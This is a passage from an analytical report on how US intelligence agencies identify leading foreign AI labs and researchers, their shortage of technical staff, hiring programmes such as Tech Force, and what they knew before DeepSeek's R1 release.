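The 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, had eight authors and a note on what each contributed. Papers like that are now rare at the leading labs. Zegart complained in the podcast that most big American AI companies no longer publish what they find or let employees talk about their work.

When a lab does publish, it may credit nearly everyone. Zegart and Johnston found that the V3 report lists 30 people from data annotation and 17 from business and compliance as authors. But DeepSeek's first paper left 53 such contributors off the author list, and 40 of them became authors on later papers. A change in the company's policy on credit could therefore look like rapid hiring.

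Author lists are also a poor guide to the importance of engineers and managers. An engineer who keeps 10,000 chips working together may contribute more to a model than a researcher who proposed a change to its design, but the researcher's work is more likely to be published. Managers decide which experiments get computing time, and one who cancels three bad projects may help the lab greatly without this appearing in any publication.

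Young researchers are especially hard to trace at DeepSeek. Mok reports in *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* that the company hired recent graduates and doctoral students from leading Chinese universities. In their first study, Zegart and Johnston had no affiliations for 22 of 223 DeepSeek authors (10%). Ten of those 22 had profiles, with an average of only 4.4 publications. In the 2026 update, 85 of 356 authors (24%) had no affiliation. Maps of DeepSeek's researchers are therefore least complete for new staff, some of whom will lead the next project.

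AI now makes it much easier to check thousands of careers by doing a lot of the tedious work. Johnston wrote AI tools to search the web for information about the authors, and Zhao and Chen used AI agents to decide whether the same name in two places referred to one person. However, these tools can't find contributions that nobody recorded.

### Why a good filter still returns mostly wrong names

Even an accurate method has trouble when the people it is looking for are rare. Suppose a field has 20,000 published authors, of whom 200 matter greatly to frontier AI. An agency builds a filter from citations, co-authors and employers. It catches 90% of the people who matter and wrongly flags only 5% of the rest:

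- Right names: 90% of 200 = 180
- Wrong names: 5% of 19,800 = 990

The filter gives the agency a list of 1,170 names, but only 15% of them are researchers who matter. For even half the names to be right, the filter could wrongly flag no more than 180 of the 19,800 other researchers, or 0.9%. It would still miss 20 of the 200 who matter, as well as anyone important who has never published.

A second check helps a lot if it uses different information. If it had the same error rates as the first filter but its mistakes were unrelated, it would keep 162 of the 180 right names and about 50 of the 990 wrong ones, so roughly three-quarters of the remaining names would be right. Asking people who have worked with the candidates might provide such a check, but another citation measure wouldn't, because it would tend to make the same mistakes as the first.

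The long list is still useful to a recruiter, who could skim 1,170 CVs, or to an analyst deciding which papers to read. But if officials treated it as a list of people to investigate, they would be investigating 990 researchers of no special importance.

### What the agencies paid for

American intelligence agencies have funded software that analyses scientific literature, mainly to find new fields. The best-known programme was Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE). The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the agencies, began it in 2011 (ODNI, *IARPA Launches New Program*, 2011).

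According to IARPA, FUSE rested on the hypothesis that a new technology leaves traces in papers and patents as it emerges. The software was to read publications in English and Chinese, pick out technical terms that seemed to mark an emerging field, rank them, and show an analyst the evidence for each. Dewey Murdick, the programme manager, told potential contractors that IARPA wanted indicators based on patterns over time (Murdick (2010), in *Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition*). One such pattern might be a term that starts in one group's papers, spreads to other groups and then appears in patents. An analyst could then look up who wrote the earliest papers, but the system's main output was a list of terms.

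There is little public evidence that FUSE changed how the agencies work. By December 2020, IARPA's *Anticipatory Intelligence* page listed it under past research. *Current and Potential Use of Technology Forecasting Tools in the Federal Government* (Sylak-Glassman, Williams and Gupta, 2016), a study that IARPA commissioned, drew on interviews with staff at 11 federal bodies. It reported that most federal technology forecasting involved no automation. The Air Force's basic research office had looked into using FUSE to spot emerging areas. The CIA's science and technology directorate used commercial tools to analyse data, and an ODNI office had used them to watch new technologies.

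Many of the officials trusted experts they knew over software. One pointed out that nobody can hold a computer model to account for a bad forecast. Another said that publication counts and the h-index may not work for young researchers. According to Sylak-Glassman and colleagues, the capabilities that officials lacked and wanted included a way to identify and track the critical people in a field. The study is ten years old and unclassified, so the agencies may have had better tools then or acquired them since. Even so, officials were still asking for this basic tool in 2016, five years after FUSE began.

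The Pentagon ran a similar pilot, Technology Watch and Horizon Scanning. It searched patents and analysed scientific articles, but only English-language articles, according to AFCEA's *Military Trolls for Disruptive Technologies*. That would have been a serious gap for anyone studying China. Analysts had to judge for themselves which technologies mattered, but the developers expected the system to help them find and contact researchers who had written influential papers, a modest form of talent mapping.

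Murdick later led the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University that has built several free trackers. Its Map of Science groups papers into clusters by how they cite each other, so a user can see which research areas are growing and which countries and organisations contribute most. Its PARAT tool compares companies by their AI papers, patents and workforce. Both are more useful for studying fields and companies than for judging individuals, and PARAT will tend to underrate a lab that keeps its best work secret.

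Agencies could easily use these trackers, but there is little public evidence of whether intelligence analysts do. CSET argues that the intelligence agencies have neglected open sources for decades in favour of classified collection. Mapping AI talent would require agencies to share information with outsiders and to compare foreign capabilities with American ones, and CSET argues that Title 50, the part of federal law that governs intelligence, makes both harder.

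In the Hoover Institution podcast, Zegart recalled Pentagon maps that show how many missiles or tanks each country has, and wished for a similar map showing where the world's leading AI researchers are. No one in the conversation mentioned a secret map of this kind.

### How labs find the same people

Labs have better information because their staff have worked with many of the people they want to hire. A recruiter can ask a new employee who was most useful at their last job. An engineer may remember who worked out why a training run kept failing, even if the resulting paper had 200 authors. In interviews, a candidate who claims to have designed part of a model has to explain why the team rejected the alternatives, and an interviewer who has worked on the same problem can usually tell whether the answer comes from experience.

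Some companies turn this knowledge into lists. In June 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was personally contacting people on a list of leading AI researchers to recruit them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Meta had offered some of his staff $100 million signing bonuses, though Meta disputed that such offers were common. The New York Times later reported an offer of about $250 million over four years to a 24-year-old who had left a doctoral programme.

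That researcher had won an outstanding-paper award at NeurIPS in 2022, so a good map of published work would probably have included him, along with many other prizewinners. Nothing in their papers would have shown which of them was worth $250 million to Meta. A large offer is evidence of a company's private judgement, and an agency can learn of it from press reports. The evidence is imperfect, since a company may also pay to weaken a rival, and most offers stay private.

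### Why governments seldom hear it

A lab has good reason to keep its ranking of its staff secret, because a competitor could use it as a hiring list. Much of the knowledge about which researchers matter most also exists only in conversations between former colleagues and in the memories of people who have interviewed hundreds of candidates, so there is no document for an official to request.

Researchers have little reason to volunteer this information either. They talk frankly to recruiters because they might get a job, but discussing colleagues with an intelligence officer gets them nothing and may breach a confidentiality agreement. Researchers from China have further reasons to be wary. Sheehan and Zhuang cite a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, in which 42% said they felt that the US government had racially profiled them. Sheehan and Zhuang also describe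 how high-profile indictments alarmed researchers, even though many of the cases later collapsed. Yet researchers from China are often best placed to say who matters at a Chinese lab, because they studied with its staff.

The rules protecting US persons add a difficulty at home, because they limit even a harmless directory of the people at American labs.

The government already holds some of this information in its immigration files. Foreign researchers who apply for visas or green cards on the grounds of extraordinary ability often submit letters in which senior colleagues explain what the applicant did and why it mattered, sometimes in more detail than any paper. But these colleagues are trying to help the applicant, American-born staff don't need such letters, and immigration officials collect them to decide individual cases. An agency could learn more by hiring someone who had recently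 worked at a leading lab, though that person's knowledge of former colleagues would go out of date as those colleagues changed jobs.

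## Do the agencies employ people who can judge AI work?

An engineer who has recently helped train a large model can often tell whether another lab's account of its training is believable, which of its results were hard to get, and who probably got them. American intelligence agencies do not publish how many such engineers they employ, so outsiders have to judge from graduate surveys, pay scales, hiring programmes and officials' remarks.

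### Few new specialists join the government

In its annual Taulbee Survey, the Computing Research Association asks university departments in the United States and Canada where their new PhDs found work. Of those who specialised in AI and graduated in 2024, 288 (62.75%) went to industry, 145 (31.59%) to universities and nine (1.96%) to government, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The government total was lowest in 2021, at two.

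Nine people is a tiny intake for every public body in two countries, so agencies can't rely on universities to send them specialists. But the figure is weak evidence of how many specialists they already have, because the survey counts only first jobs, and only from departments that reply. It would miss a mathematician who learned machine learning at the NSA, or an engineer who joined the CIA after five years at Google. Many good engineers at the labs have no doctorate in AI, and the survey would miss people like them too.

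Agencies have even fewer candidates to choose from because a security clearance generally requires American citizenship. In 2024, 55% of the people who earned AI software doctorates at American universities were nonresidents, mostly foreign students on temporary visas.

### Pay, shares and clearances

In 2025 the ordinary federal pay scale stopped at $195,200. The median software engineer in the AI industry earned over $500,000, according to *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, published in March 2026 by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with President Trump. The industry figure comes from Levels.fyi, a website where employees report their own pay, so it may be too high. Bonuses can raise a federal employee's total to $250,600. The Office of Personnel Management can allow more for a few critical posts, and the Pentagon can hire a limited number of experts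 outside the usual rules. Even with these exceptions, federal pay is far below what labs offer their most sought-after researchers.

Joining the government may cost a recruit even more in shares than in salary. Officials cannot work on matters that affect their own investments, so someone from a lab may have to sell most of their stake in it. The rule sensibly stops people who own OpenAI shares from ranking OpenAI against its rivals, but it is most expensive for the people who know the labs best.

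Recruits may also wait a long time for a security clearance. A committee of the National Academies, which advise the government on science, put the wait at 18 months or more and warned that top candidates give up (the National Academies' *Leveraging Expertise from the Full U.S. S&T Ecosystem*). The study dates from about 2022, and the process may be faster now. With an 18-month wait, an engineer who left a lab in spring 2025 would have started work in autumn 2026. The lead among Chinese models changed three times in the second half of that period.

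### A hiring drive, then cuts

The Biden administration's AI Talent Surge hired around 250 people between October 2023 and October 2024, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force*. They went to agencies across the government, most of which have nothing to do with intelligence. Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security included plans to train staff and simplify immigration, according to Government Executive's *White House memo on AI national security includes workforce training* (2024).

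A few months later, in February 2025, the Trump administration dismissed probationary and short-term workers, including some of the technologists on a one-year fellowship programme, according to FedScoop's *GSA announces a fresh cohort of Presidential Innovation Fellows*. New employees are usually on probation and have the least legal protection, so such dismissals fall heavily on people the government has just hired for new skills. The administration also closed 18F, a team that built software for other agencies. FedScoop's *Cisco, Scale AI among new batch of Tech Force partners* cites OPM data showing that the government lost more than 16,500 IT workers between Trump taking office and June 2026. Most of them probably maintained computer systems and never studied AI, and OPM's public data generally leave out the main intelligence agencies.

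The public record on those agencies is thinner. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, announced that she would cut ODNI's staff by more than 40% by the end of September. A smaller ODNI has fewer people to notice when two agencies are studying the same Chinese lab and no agency is studying another lab. The announced percentage doesn't show how many of those who left understood AI.

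Recruitment to the intelligence services was picking up by May 2026, after a year of freezes and cuts, according to Intelligence Online's *US intelligence candidates asked to demonstrate Trump loyalty* (2026). Recruiters were also weighing candidates' politics heavily, which is likely to put off some specialists who have plenty of other offers. In September Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said the agency was meeting all its hiring goals and taking on its largest class of operations officers in 20 years (MeriTalk's *CIA Seeks More Technical Workforce for China Tech Race*). Operations officers recruit and handle secret sources, so if one persuades a Chinese engineer to talk, someone else may have to judge whether the engineer's answers make sense.

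### What officials say they lack

Ellis said in the same speech that the CIA needs more expertise in science and technology, and that much of the information it wants is now in the private sector. He hopes that in five years the agency will have a small, elite workforce with "more technical background than it has today."

Business knowledge may be just as scarce. To identify a leading lab, an analyst may have to work out who really owns it, whether its revenue could pay for the chips it reportedly has, and why a cloud company has invested in it. Casey Blackburn, who ran ODNI's new office for economic security and emerging technology, said in May 2024 that the agencies were very short of business acumen (The Washington Times (2024)). Beth Sanner, who had spent decades in intelligence, said at the same event, "We literally do not have the talent pool."

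Officials who want money or recruits have a reason to stress shortages, but Sanner had already left, and part of her evidence reflected badly on her. She had once turned down an employee who wanted to take a business degree at an Ivy League university, knowing that the agency would lose such a graduate to the private sector. She thought the agencies should try harder to attract people in mid-career.

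### Talking to companies

Agencies could fill some of these gaps by asking outsiders. But according to the National Academies committee, they encouraged their scientists to communicate as little as possible with colleagues elsewhere, including in other parts of the government. At open conferences, intelligence scientists often had to wear badges that read "U.S. Government" and named no department, so other attendees could tell that they worked for an intelligence agency. They generally listened without taking part.

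Analysts have good reasons to be cautious about consulting outside experts. An analyst's question can reveal what the agency is interested in. If the analyst asks a chip engineer whether 2,000 chips of a certain type could have trained a certain model, the engineer learns which company's claim the agency doubts. The analyst also has to follow the rules on US persons when handling anything the conversation reveals about American people and companies. A researcher at Epoch AI has neither problem and can call the engineer directly.

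Some academics and company scientists in turn distrust the agencies, and avoid them because they object to things the agencies have done. Those who take a temporary post with a top-level clearance must submit their writing for review for the rest of their lives, a serious drawback for anyone whose career depends on publishing. The committee recommended more temporary posts at lower levels of clearance, and travel money for agency scientists to attend conferences and give talks.

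The CIA has since opened an Office of Corporate Partnerships as a single point of contact for industry. ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (2026) reports that by September 2026 it had dealt with Amazon, Google, Dell and SpaceX. The office should help companies that want to sell to the CIA, but it may be less useful to an analyst with a technical question, especially if every question has to go through it.

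### Where the agencies are stronger

Judging AI work takes far fewer people than producing it. A few dozen good specialists with access to the right models could probably cover all the leading foreign labs. CAISI's tests of DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models show that a public body can do this kind of work competently, and the intelligence agencies can draw on several sources of talent.

The NSA probably employs more mathematicians than any other American organisation. Many of them could learn machine learning quickly, because it relies on linear algebra, probability and optimisation. The agency supports four laboratories, some in partnership with universities, that can do classified work. It has also paid for open research. It learned early about Spark, a widely used program for analysing large amounts of data, because it worked with the laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, that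 developed the program.

NSA staff now get direct experience of new models. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the agency has a key role in the government's voluntary testing programme. Under an arrangement with Anthropic, cleared AI specialists also work alongside NSA staff to evaluate commercial models and make them more secure, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). A reorganisation due to begin in October 2026 was to give the agency an AI centre that would be fully running by January 2027.

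DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and IARPA, its intelligence counterpart, hire programme managers from universities and companies for a few years at a time. A manager who reads dozens of proposals in one field, funds some and checks the results learns which groups can do what they promise. That is close to the knowledge an agency needs for talent mapping, but managers take much of it with them when their terms end.

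The Energy Department's national laboratories run some of the world's largest supercomputers, so their engineers know how hard it is to keep thousands of chips working together. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit, runs a computing centre that works on classified problems for the NSA. Commercial contractors offer narrower help. Datenna, which collects Chinese records, sells analysts a tool that shows a professor's research, its funding and any company that grew out of the research. Martijn Rasser, Datenna's managing director and a former CIA officer, told The Washington Times that users need neither Mandarin nor programming skills.

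Rasser was selling a product, and an agency still needs someone who can tell whether a contractor's report is good. Scott Kupor, OPM's director and the vice-chair of the Super Intelligence Force, has said that the government relies very heavily on contractors and consultants and has less homegrown talent in core AI (Fox Business' *Inside the Trump administration's AI 'Tech Force' designed to modernize the government*). Experience with codes or supercomputers only partly transfers to judging AI work. Someone who has never trained a frontier model may not know which ideas the labs tried and dropped, because labs rarely publish their failures.

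### The argument that the best parts are hidden

Outsiders may see only the agencies' weaker side. *EA is underestimating intelligence agencies and this is dangerous*, a post on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good), makes this argument. Units with interesting work and good managers keep their staff, so most of the people who leave and talk about their experience come from badly run units. Agencies also benefit from seeming dull, since rivals pay less attention to an office that looks incompetent.

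The first part of this argument is sound. Suppose an agency has 1,000 people in weak units, which lose 20% of their staff each year, and 200 in a strong unit, which loses 5%. Each year 200 people leave the weak units and ten leave the strong one. The strong unit has one in six of the staff but supplies fewer than one in 20 of the leavers, so an outsider who interviewed leavers would badly underestimate it.

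In a famous precedent, mathematicians at GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, worked out the principles of public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, several years before academics published them. The method now protects much of the internet's traffic. GCHQ kept its discovery secret until 1997.

This shows that a strong secret AI team could exist, but the lack of a public trace is poor evidence that one does. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that the NSA has such a team, and that a secret team would leave no public trace 95% of the time. Finding no trace should lower the 30% only to about 29%. The lack of a trace is almost as likely with a secret team as without one, so neither side should rely on it much. The post acknowledges that there is little good data.

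Public records could help show which of the two views is right. An agency's AI team would need people with experience at the labs, and the number of such people is limited. A researcher could sample American authors at the main AI conferences, look them up a few years later, and count how many had stopped publishing and had no publicly known employer. The result would be rough, because people vanish from public records for many reasons, but if many experts in training large models were missing, that would be good evidence of such a team. GCHQ's mathematicians were much harder to detect, since they needed little more than pencil and paper.

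Orders from people who can see the agencies' secret work are better evidence of what the agencies can do than gossip from former staff. In June 2026, the White House ordered the agencies to catch up with publicly available AI. It also gave officials 90 days to plan how every part of the national security enterprise would get adequate computing power, which suggests that some parts lacked it. A well-equipped team could still exist within a poorly equipped system, most likely in the NSA's work on hacking and codes. The evidence for a hidden group that understands frontier AI more broadly is weak, and insiders' repeated requests for more technical staff are some evidence against it.

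### RAND's exercises

Agencies may have to judge AI claims in days, during a crisis. RAND, a nonprofit research institution that does a lot of work for the Pentagon, ran six sessions of its Two Moonshots exercise to see how policymakers might respond. Participants advised a simulated National Security Advisor and recommended a course of action for the president. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, October 2025) reports the results.

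In the scenario, participants first read intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 12 months. AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Participants then heard that a leading American company had passed a performance threshold, claimed that this amounted to AGI, and asked the government for direct support.

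Both stages depended on technical claims that participants had to assess for themselves: whether China could reach AGI in a year, and whether the American company had already reached it. Participants debated what was holding the companies back, and many favoured investment and looser energy rules. They also disagreed about whether the first country to reach AGI would keep its advantage. Those who expected a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would mean bypassing normal government procedures. A mistaken technical judgement could therefore lead to a dangerous policy, especially if China saw the response as a threat.

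Participants wanted the government to understand frontier AI at home and abroad, and to be able to assess quickly how long a lead from AGI would last. They also wanted an established way of working with the companies.

These sessions are useful evidence of what policymakers would ask for, but weaker evidence of what the agencies can do. The organisers invented the intelligence about the Chinese programme and gave it to the participants, so the sessions did not test whether an agency could have found it. The organisers also built the scenario around disputed technical claims, so it is unsurprising that participants wanted help with them. All six runs used the same scenario, and a real crisis might bring in specialists who weren't in the room.

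### The 2026 remedies

Section 5 of Trump's June memorandum has three measures to recruit or train people. In section 5(a), he told agencies to use their special hiring and pay powers, along with OPM's new recruitment programmes, to hire technical AI staff faster. He set no deadline and created no new pay scale.

OPM launched the largest of those programmes, Tech Force, in December 2025 to place 1,000 people, mostly early in their careers, in agencies for two years. Salaries were to be about $130,000 to $195,000 (Duffy (2025), in *US government launches ‘Tech Force’ to hire AI talent*). OPM hoped to have most of them at work by the end of March 2026. In May only ten had started, and Kupor said he was "learning the government hiring process does take time," according to Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026).

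The number of Tech Force engineers reached about 60 in June and 500 by mid-November, half the goal (FedScoop, *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers*, 2026). An Energy Department official said that hires take too long to onboard even after Tech Force has found them. In August, OPM told agencies to put technology recruitment at the centre of their staffing plans and set a target for at least 33% of outside hires to be early-career (Newhouse, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*, 2026).

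Five hundred people is twice as many as the AI Talent Surge recruited. But Tech Force is mainly for modernising the government's own systems, and the examples Kupor gave at its launch ranged from AI for drones to a savings platform at the tax office. One example, improving intelligence at the State Department, is closer to what the agencies need. A recent graduate may be very good at such work without being able to judge a claim from DeepSeek. Kupor plans separate recruitment tracks for particular departments, and one for technical intelligence would be much more relevant.

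Section 5(b) is better suited to the problem. By October 3, 2026, OPM was to begin setting up an AI National Security Strategic Reserve, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes as a group of top non-governmental experts. The public text doesn't specify how OPM would choose, clear or pay them. The America First Policy Institute had proposed a similar arrangement in March, with people working for the government for up to 130 days a year while keeping their jobs in industry. That would keep their knowledge current and make the pay gap matter less.

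Small Wars Journal calls the idea untested and expects trouble with clearances, intellectual property and pay. Conflicts of interest could be worse, since the person best able to judge a lab's work probably works for one of its competitors. OPM would also have to decide who the top experts are, so it would need some of the talent mapping that the agencies find difficult. Two months after the deadline, there was little public sign that the reserve had any members.

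The Director of National Intelligence and the defence secretary had the same deadline, under section 5(c), to develop and introduce an AI curriculum for national security staff, covering the use of AI systems and the capabilities and limits of the latest models. *AI skills are becoming part of the hiring baseline* (Novelly, 2026) reports that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, was already changing its training for new and existing employees in June. There is little public information about the wider curriculum. A good course could teach thousands of analysts what a benchmark score means and when to distrust it, though the course would need revising every few months.

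## What did the agencies miss about DeepSeek, and have they done better since?

DeepSeek's release of R1 on January 20, 2025 was the best public test of whether American agencies can spot a leading foreign lab. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers, and DeepSeek reported that it matched or beat OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks. A week later the chipmaker Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value in one day, according to Mok. Critics soon asked why the intelligence agencies had not anticipated R1.

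### What was public before January 2025

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer. Chinese journalists wrote admiring profiles of DeepSeek that year, covering its plan to build artificial general intelligence and even the size of its new office, according to *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an early 2025 opinion article in The Cipher Brief. Liang also gave interviews to the Chinese outlet Waves in 2023 and 2024 (Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*). The second, which MR Online has published in translation, followed the release of V2, a model so cheap to use that it started a price war among Chinese AI companies.

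DeepSeek gave its models away, beginning with a coding model in November 2023. By autumn 2024, American military personnel were downloading its code onto their work computers, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon workers used DeepSeek’s chatbot for days before block* (2025).

In November 2024 DeepSeek released a preview of R1. *Deepseek: The Quiet Giant Leading China’s AI Race*, a profile in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, said the model had beaten o1 on several reasoning benchmarks and called DeepSeek "the Chinese AI lab to watch." A technology blog discussed the profile on December 31 (ArnoldIT's *Chinese AI Lab Deepseek Grinds Ahead…Allegedly* (2024)), so it was public about three weeks before R1's full release. The DeepSeek-V3 report had come out a few days before the blog post.

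By New Year, anyone could find out who ran and funded the lab, and could download and test its models. The main things they could not learn were how many chips it had and how it had got them.

### What officials said when R1 appeared

On January 27, President Trump called DeepSeek a wake-up call. The next day his press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, repeated the phrase and said that the National Security Council was reviewing the app's implications (Shalal, Shepardson and Singh, *Trump’s crypto tsar says IP theft possible in DeepSeek’s shock rise*). David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said the country could not be complacent, and took the episode as proof that Trump had been right to rescind President Biden's AI safety rules (Fortune, 2025). Sacks also said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models (Semafor, *US raises DeepSeek security concerns*,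 2025).

The Pentagon treated DeepSeek mainly as a computer security problem. Its IT agency began blocking the website late on January 28, after staff had been connecting to Chinese servers for at least two days. In February, Senator Ted Budd wrote to the Pentagon's chief information officer about the use of DeepSeek on work devices (Budd 2025).

The Senate Intelligence Committee oversees the intelligence agencies. In the same week, its vice-chair, Senator Mark Warner, asked whether DeepSeek was as powerful as it claimed, and passed on a suggestion that China might be lying (Bloomberg Government's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025)). Doubts about the cost were reasonable, but an engineer with enough chips could have tested the model's abilities within days.

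There is less on record from the Biden side. The Cipher Brief's opinion article says senior policymakers from both administrations said they were surprised, but it names none of them. But Ben Buchanan, who advised Biden on AI, told the journalist Ezra Klein in a March 2025 interview that the White House had been watching DeepSeek since around November 2023.

None of these statements is very good evidence of what the agencies knew. A new administration has little to lose by expressing surprise at something that developed under its predecessor, and a former official has an obvious reason to say that the previous administration was paying attention.

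### Did the agencies know about the lab?

There are four main explanations for the surprise: the agencies did not know about DeepSeek, they knew about it but underestimated it, they warned policymakers who took no notice, or the surprise was mostly in markets and politics.

Complete ignorance is the least likely explanation. If Buchanan is right, the president's advisers were following DeepSeek for more than a year, so the agencies that brief them had probably heard of it. But Buchanan said in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* that he had never worked in the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies, so he can speak only for the White House.

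The Cipher Brief's article cites the Pentagon's use of DeepSeek in autumn 2024 as a sign that some national security staff knew about its capabilities. But Bloomberg's source said the downloads did not worry the Pentagon's security teams because they had not realised that DeepSeek was Chinese. Staff who install a free coding tool are also unlikely to tell intelligence analysts about it.

Knowledge of the company was patchy. The blogger behind From the New World, who works on AI policy in Washington, never heard anyone there mention DeepSeek in 2024. In December 2025 Warner said that the United States had seriously expanded its spying on AI, chips and biotechnology only in the previous two to three years (Newsio (2025)). The agencies therefore had at most about two years' practice before DeepSeek released R1.

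The opinion article suggests that analysts could have found DeepSeek by following Chinese subsidies, since its home city, Hangzhou, offers AI developers up to 250 million yuan (about $34 million) a year towards computing costs. That seems much easier in hindsight. Hangzhou is also home to Alibaba and many smaller technology companies, so analysts who followed the subsidies would have had a long list of companies to check. They could have got a much shorter list by testing the best free Chinese models.

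### Did they underestimate it?

OpenAI was better placed than any agency to judge its rivals' progress, but DeepSeek still surprised it. Katrina Mulligan, who manages the company's relations with military and intelligence officials, said that before releasing its first reasoning model in September 2024, OpenAI told senior officials, including some at the National Security Council and the Energy Department, that it was four to six months ahead. That estimate was about right, as DeepSeek's R1 arrived a little over four months after the release. But Mulligan said OpenAI had not expected the first lab to catch up to be Chinese, and that this was jarring for the company, its competitors and the government (The Washington Times (2025)).

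Analysts in Washington had another reason to rank DeepSeek too low. Export controls on chips rested on the idea that computing power largely decides who leads in AI, which Buchanan had argued since 2020. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips when the largest American labs were using tens of thousands, so an analyst who judged labs too heavily by computing power would have put it well down the list. The idea was not wrong, though, and Chinese labs still complain about a shortage of chips.

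Some well-informed people think the agencies made this mistake. Zegart said in the Hoover Institution podcast that DeepSeek surprised the CIA but not the AI faculty at Stanford, who had been following it for a couple of years. She did not say how she knew the CIA was surprised, and the faculty were speaking a few weeks after the event, when it is easy to remember having expected it. Chip Usher of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, told The Cipher Brief that he would "hazard a guess" that the agencies had not identified DeepSeek as close to a breakthrough. He based this on how markets and policymakers had reacted and said he had not seen the current intelligence. He also wants the agencies to spend more on this kind of work, which gives him a reason to find fault.

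Of the four explanations, underestimation still best fits the evidence about the agencies. An analyst could have known all about DeepSeek, read the November preview and still judged, as OpenAI did, that an American company would catch up first.

### Did policymakers ignore a warning?

There is almost no public evidence that the agencies warned about DeepSeek and were ignored. Officials whose warnings were ignored usually have a strong reason to tell a journalist, particularly when people are blaming them for the failure. Nobody seems to have done so, which is modest evidence that there was no such warning.

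DeepSeek released R1 on the day of Trump's inauguration, and the eight weeks between the preview and the full release fell almost entirely within the handover between administrations. If an agency circulated a warning in December, many of the officials who read it were about to leave their jobs, and their successors may never have seen it.

Classification matters most here, because outsiders cannot see what the agencies wrote about DeepSeek in 2024, how confident they were, or who read it. A single dated assessment and its distribution list could settle most of the dispute. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether an agency missed DeepSeek or gave a warning that went unread. Even Warner's public doubts could mean that he had received no clear briefing, or that he had received one and could not discuss it.

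### Was the surprise mostly in markets and politics?

DeepSeek had published the low cost of V3's training run a month before the January 27 stock crash, and R1 had been out for a week. No major technical fact became public that day. The main change was that DeepSeek's free app had become hugely popular, and investors noticed. People compared V3's $5.576 million, which covered only the final training run, with an estimated $79 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DeepSeek and the Race to Develop Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

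Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who was advising the White House, called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment" (FDD's *‘AI’s Sputnik Moment’* (2025)). The comparison may be more apt than he intended, because American intelligence had expected the Soviet Union to launch a satellite, but the launch still shocked the public.

Specialists disagreed about how surprising R1 was. Froman (2025) wrote in *DeepSeek: Making Sense of the Reaction—and Overreaction* that the app had stunned many researchers as well as investors. Elizabeth Economy, who hosted the Hoover Institution podcast, had attended a meeting where people from American AI companies were not surprised at all. Both accounts can be true, since a researcher might have known that DeepSeek was good and still have been surprised by how little it spent.

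A fall in Nvidia's share price is therefore poor evidence of an intelligence failure. It would be stronger evidence if the agencies' job included predicting how a foreign technology will affect American companies, as Usher thinks it should. The agencies may have done no worse than OpenAI at the narrower task of identifying which labs were near the frontier, though a few specialists writing in public did better than either.

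### What investigators concluded afterwards

The House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party published a report on DeepSeek in April 2025, but it mostly covers the company's conduct and does not examine what the agencies had known. Some of its findings are easy to check. DeepSeek states in its privacy policy that the app sends users' data to China, and anyone can see the model avoid questions about Tiananmen Square. The committee also said the app's web login page contains a link to China Mobile, a state-owned company, but acknowledged that nobody had confirmed how much data passes that way.

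Its finding on distillation is weaker. The committee relied on private statements from American companies to conclude that it was "highly likely" DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation. OpenAI wrote that DeepSeek employees had got round its safeguards to extract its models' reasoning, and had used its models to grade answers and filter training data. OpenAI was in a good position to know because it can see who uses its service, but it is also a competitor, and the public cannot inspect its evidence. Using a model's outputs in this way clearly breaks OpenAI's terms of use, but that does not by itself make it unlawful.

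On chips, the committee said that DeepSeek reportedly uses tens of thousands that are "currently restricted" from export to China. It took the numbers from an estimate by SemiAnalysis. They look less damning beside the dates when the restrictions began:

| Nvidia chip | SemiAnalysis estimate | When Nvidia could sell it to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | Until autumn 2022 |
| H800 | 10,000 | Until October 2023 |
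| H20 | 30,000 | Until April 2025 |
| H100 | 10,000 | Not after autumn 2022, about when it went on sale |

High-Flyer began assembling its cluster of 10,000 A100s before the controls. So perhaps 50,000 of the 60,000 chips could have reached DeepSeek lawfully, and only the H100s are strong evidence of smuggling. The committee also said that Singapore had charged three people in connection with illegal exports of Nvidia chips to DeepSeek, but the charges were for fraud, and the link to Nvidia's chips came from press reports.

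The part of the report most relevant to national security agencies is its recommendation that they monitor China's progress towards highly advanced AI. The committee suggested that they identify the companies, researchers, data centres, energy projects and smuggling networks that matter most, which is nearly the whole job. It called the government's efforts to prevent strategic surprise "piecemeal" and evidently thought that nobody was doing the job well enough.

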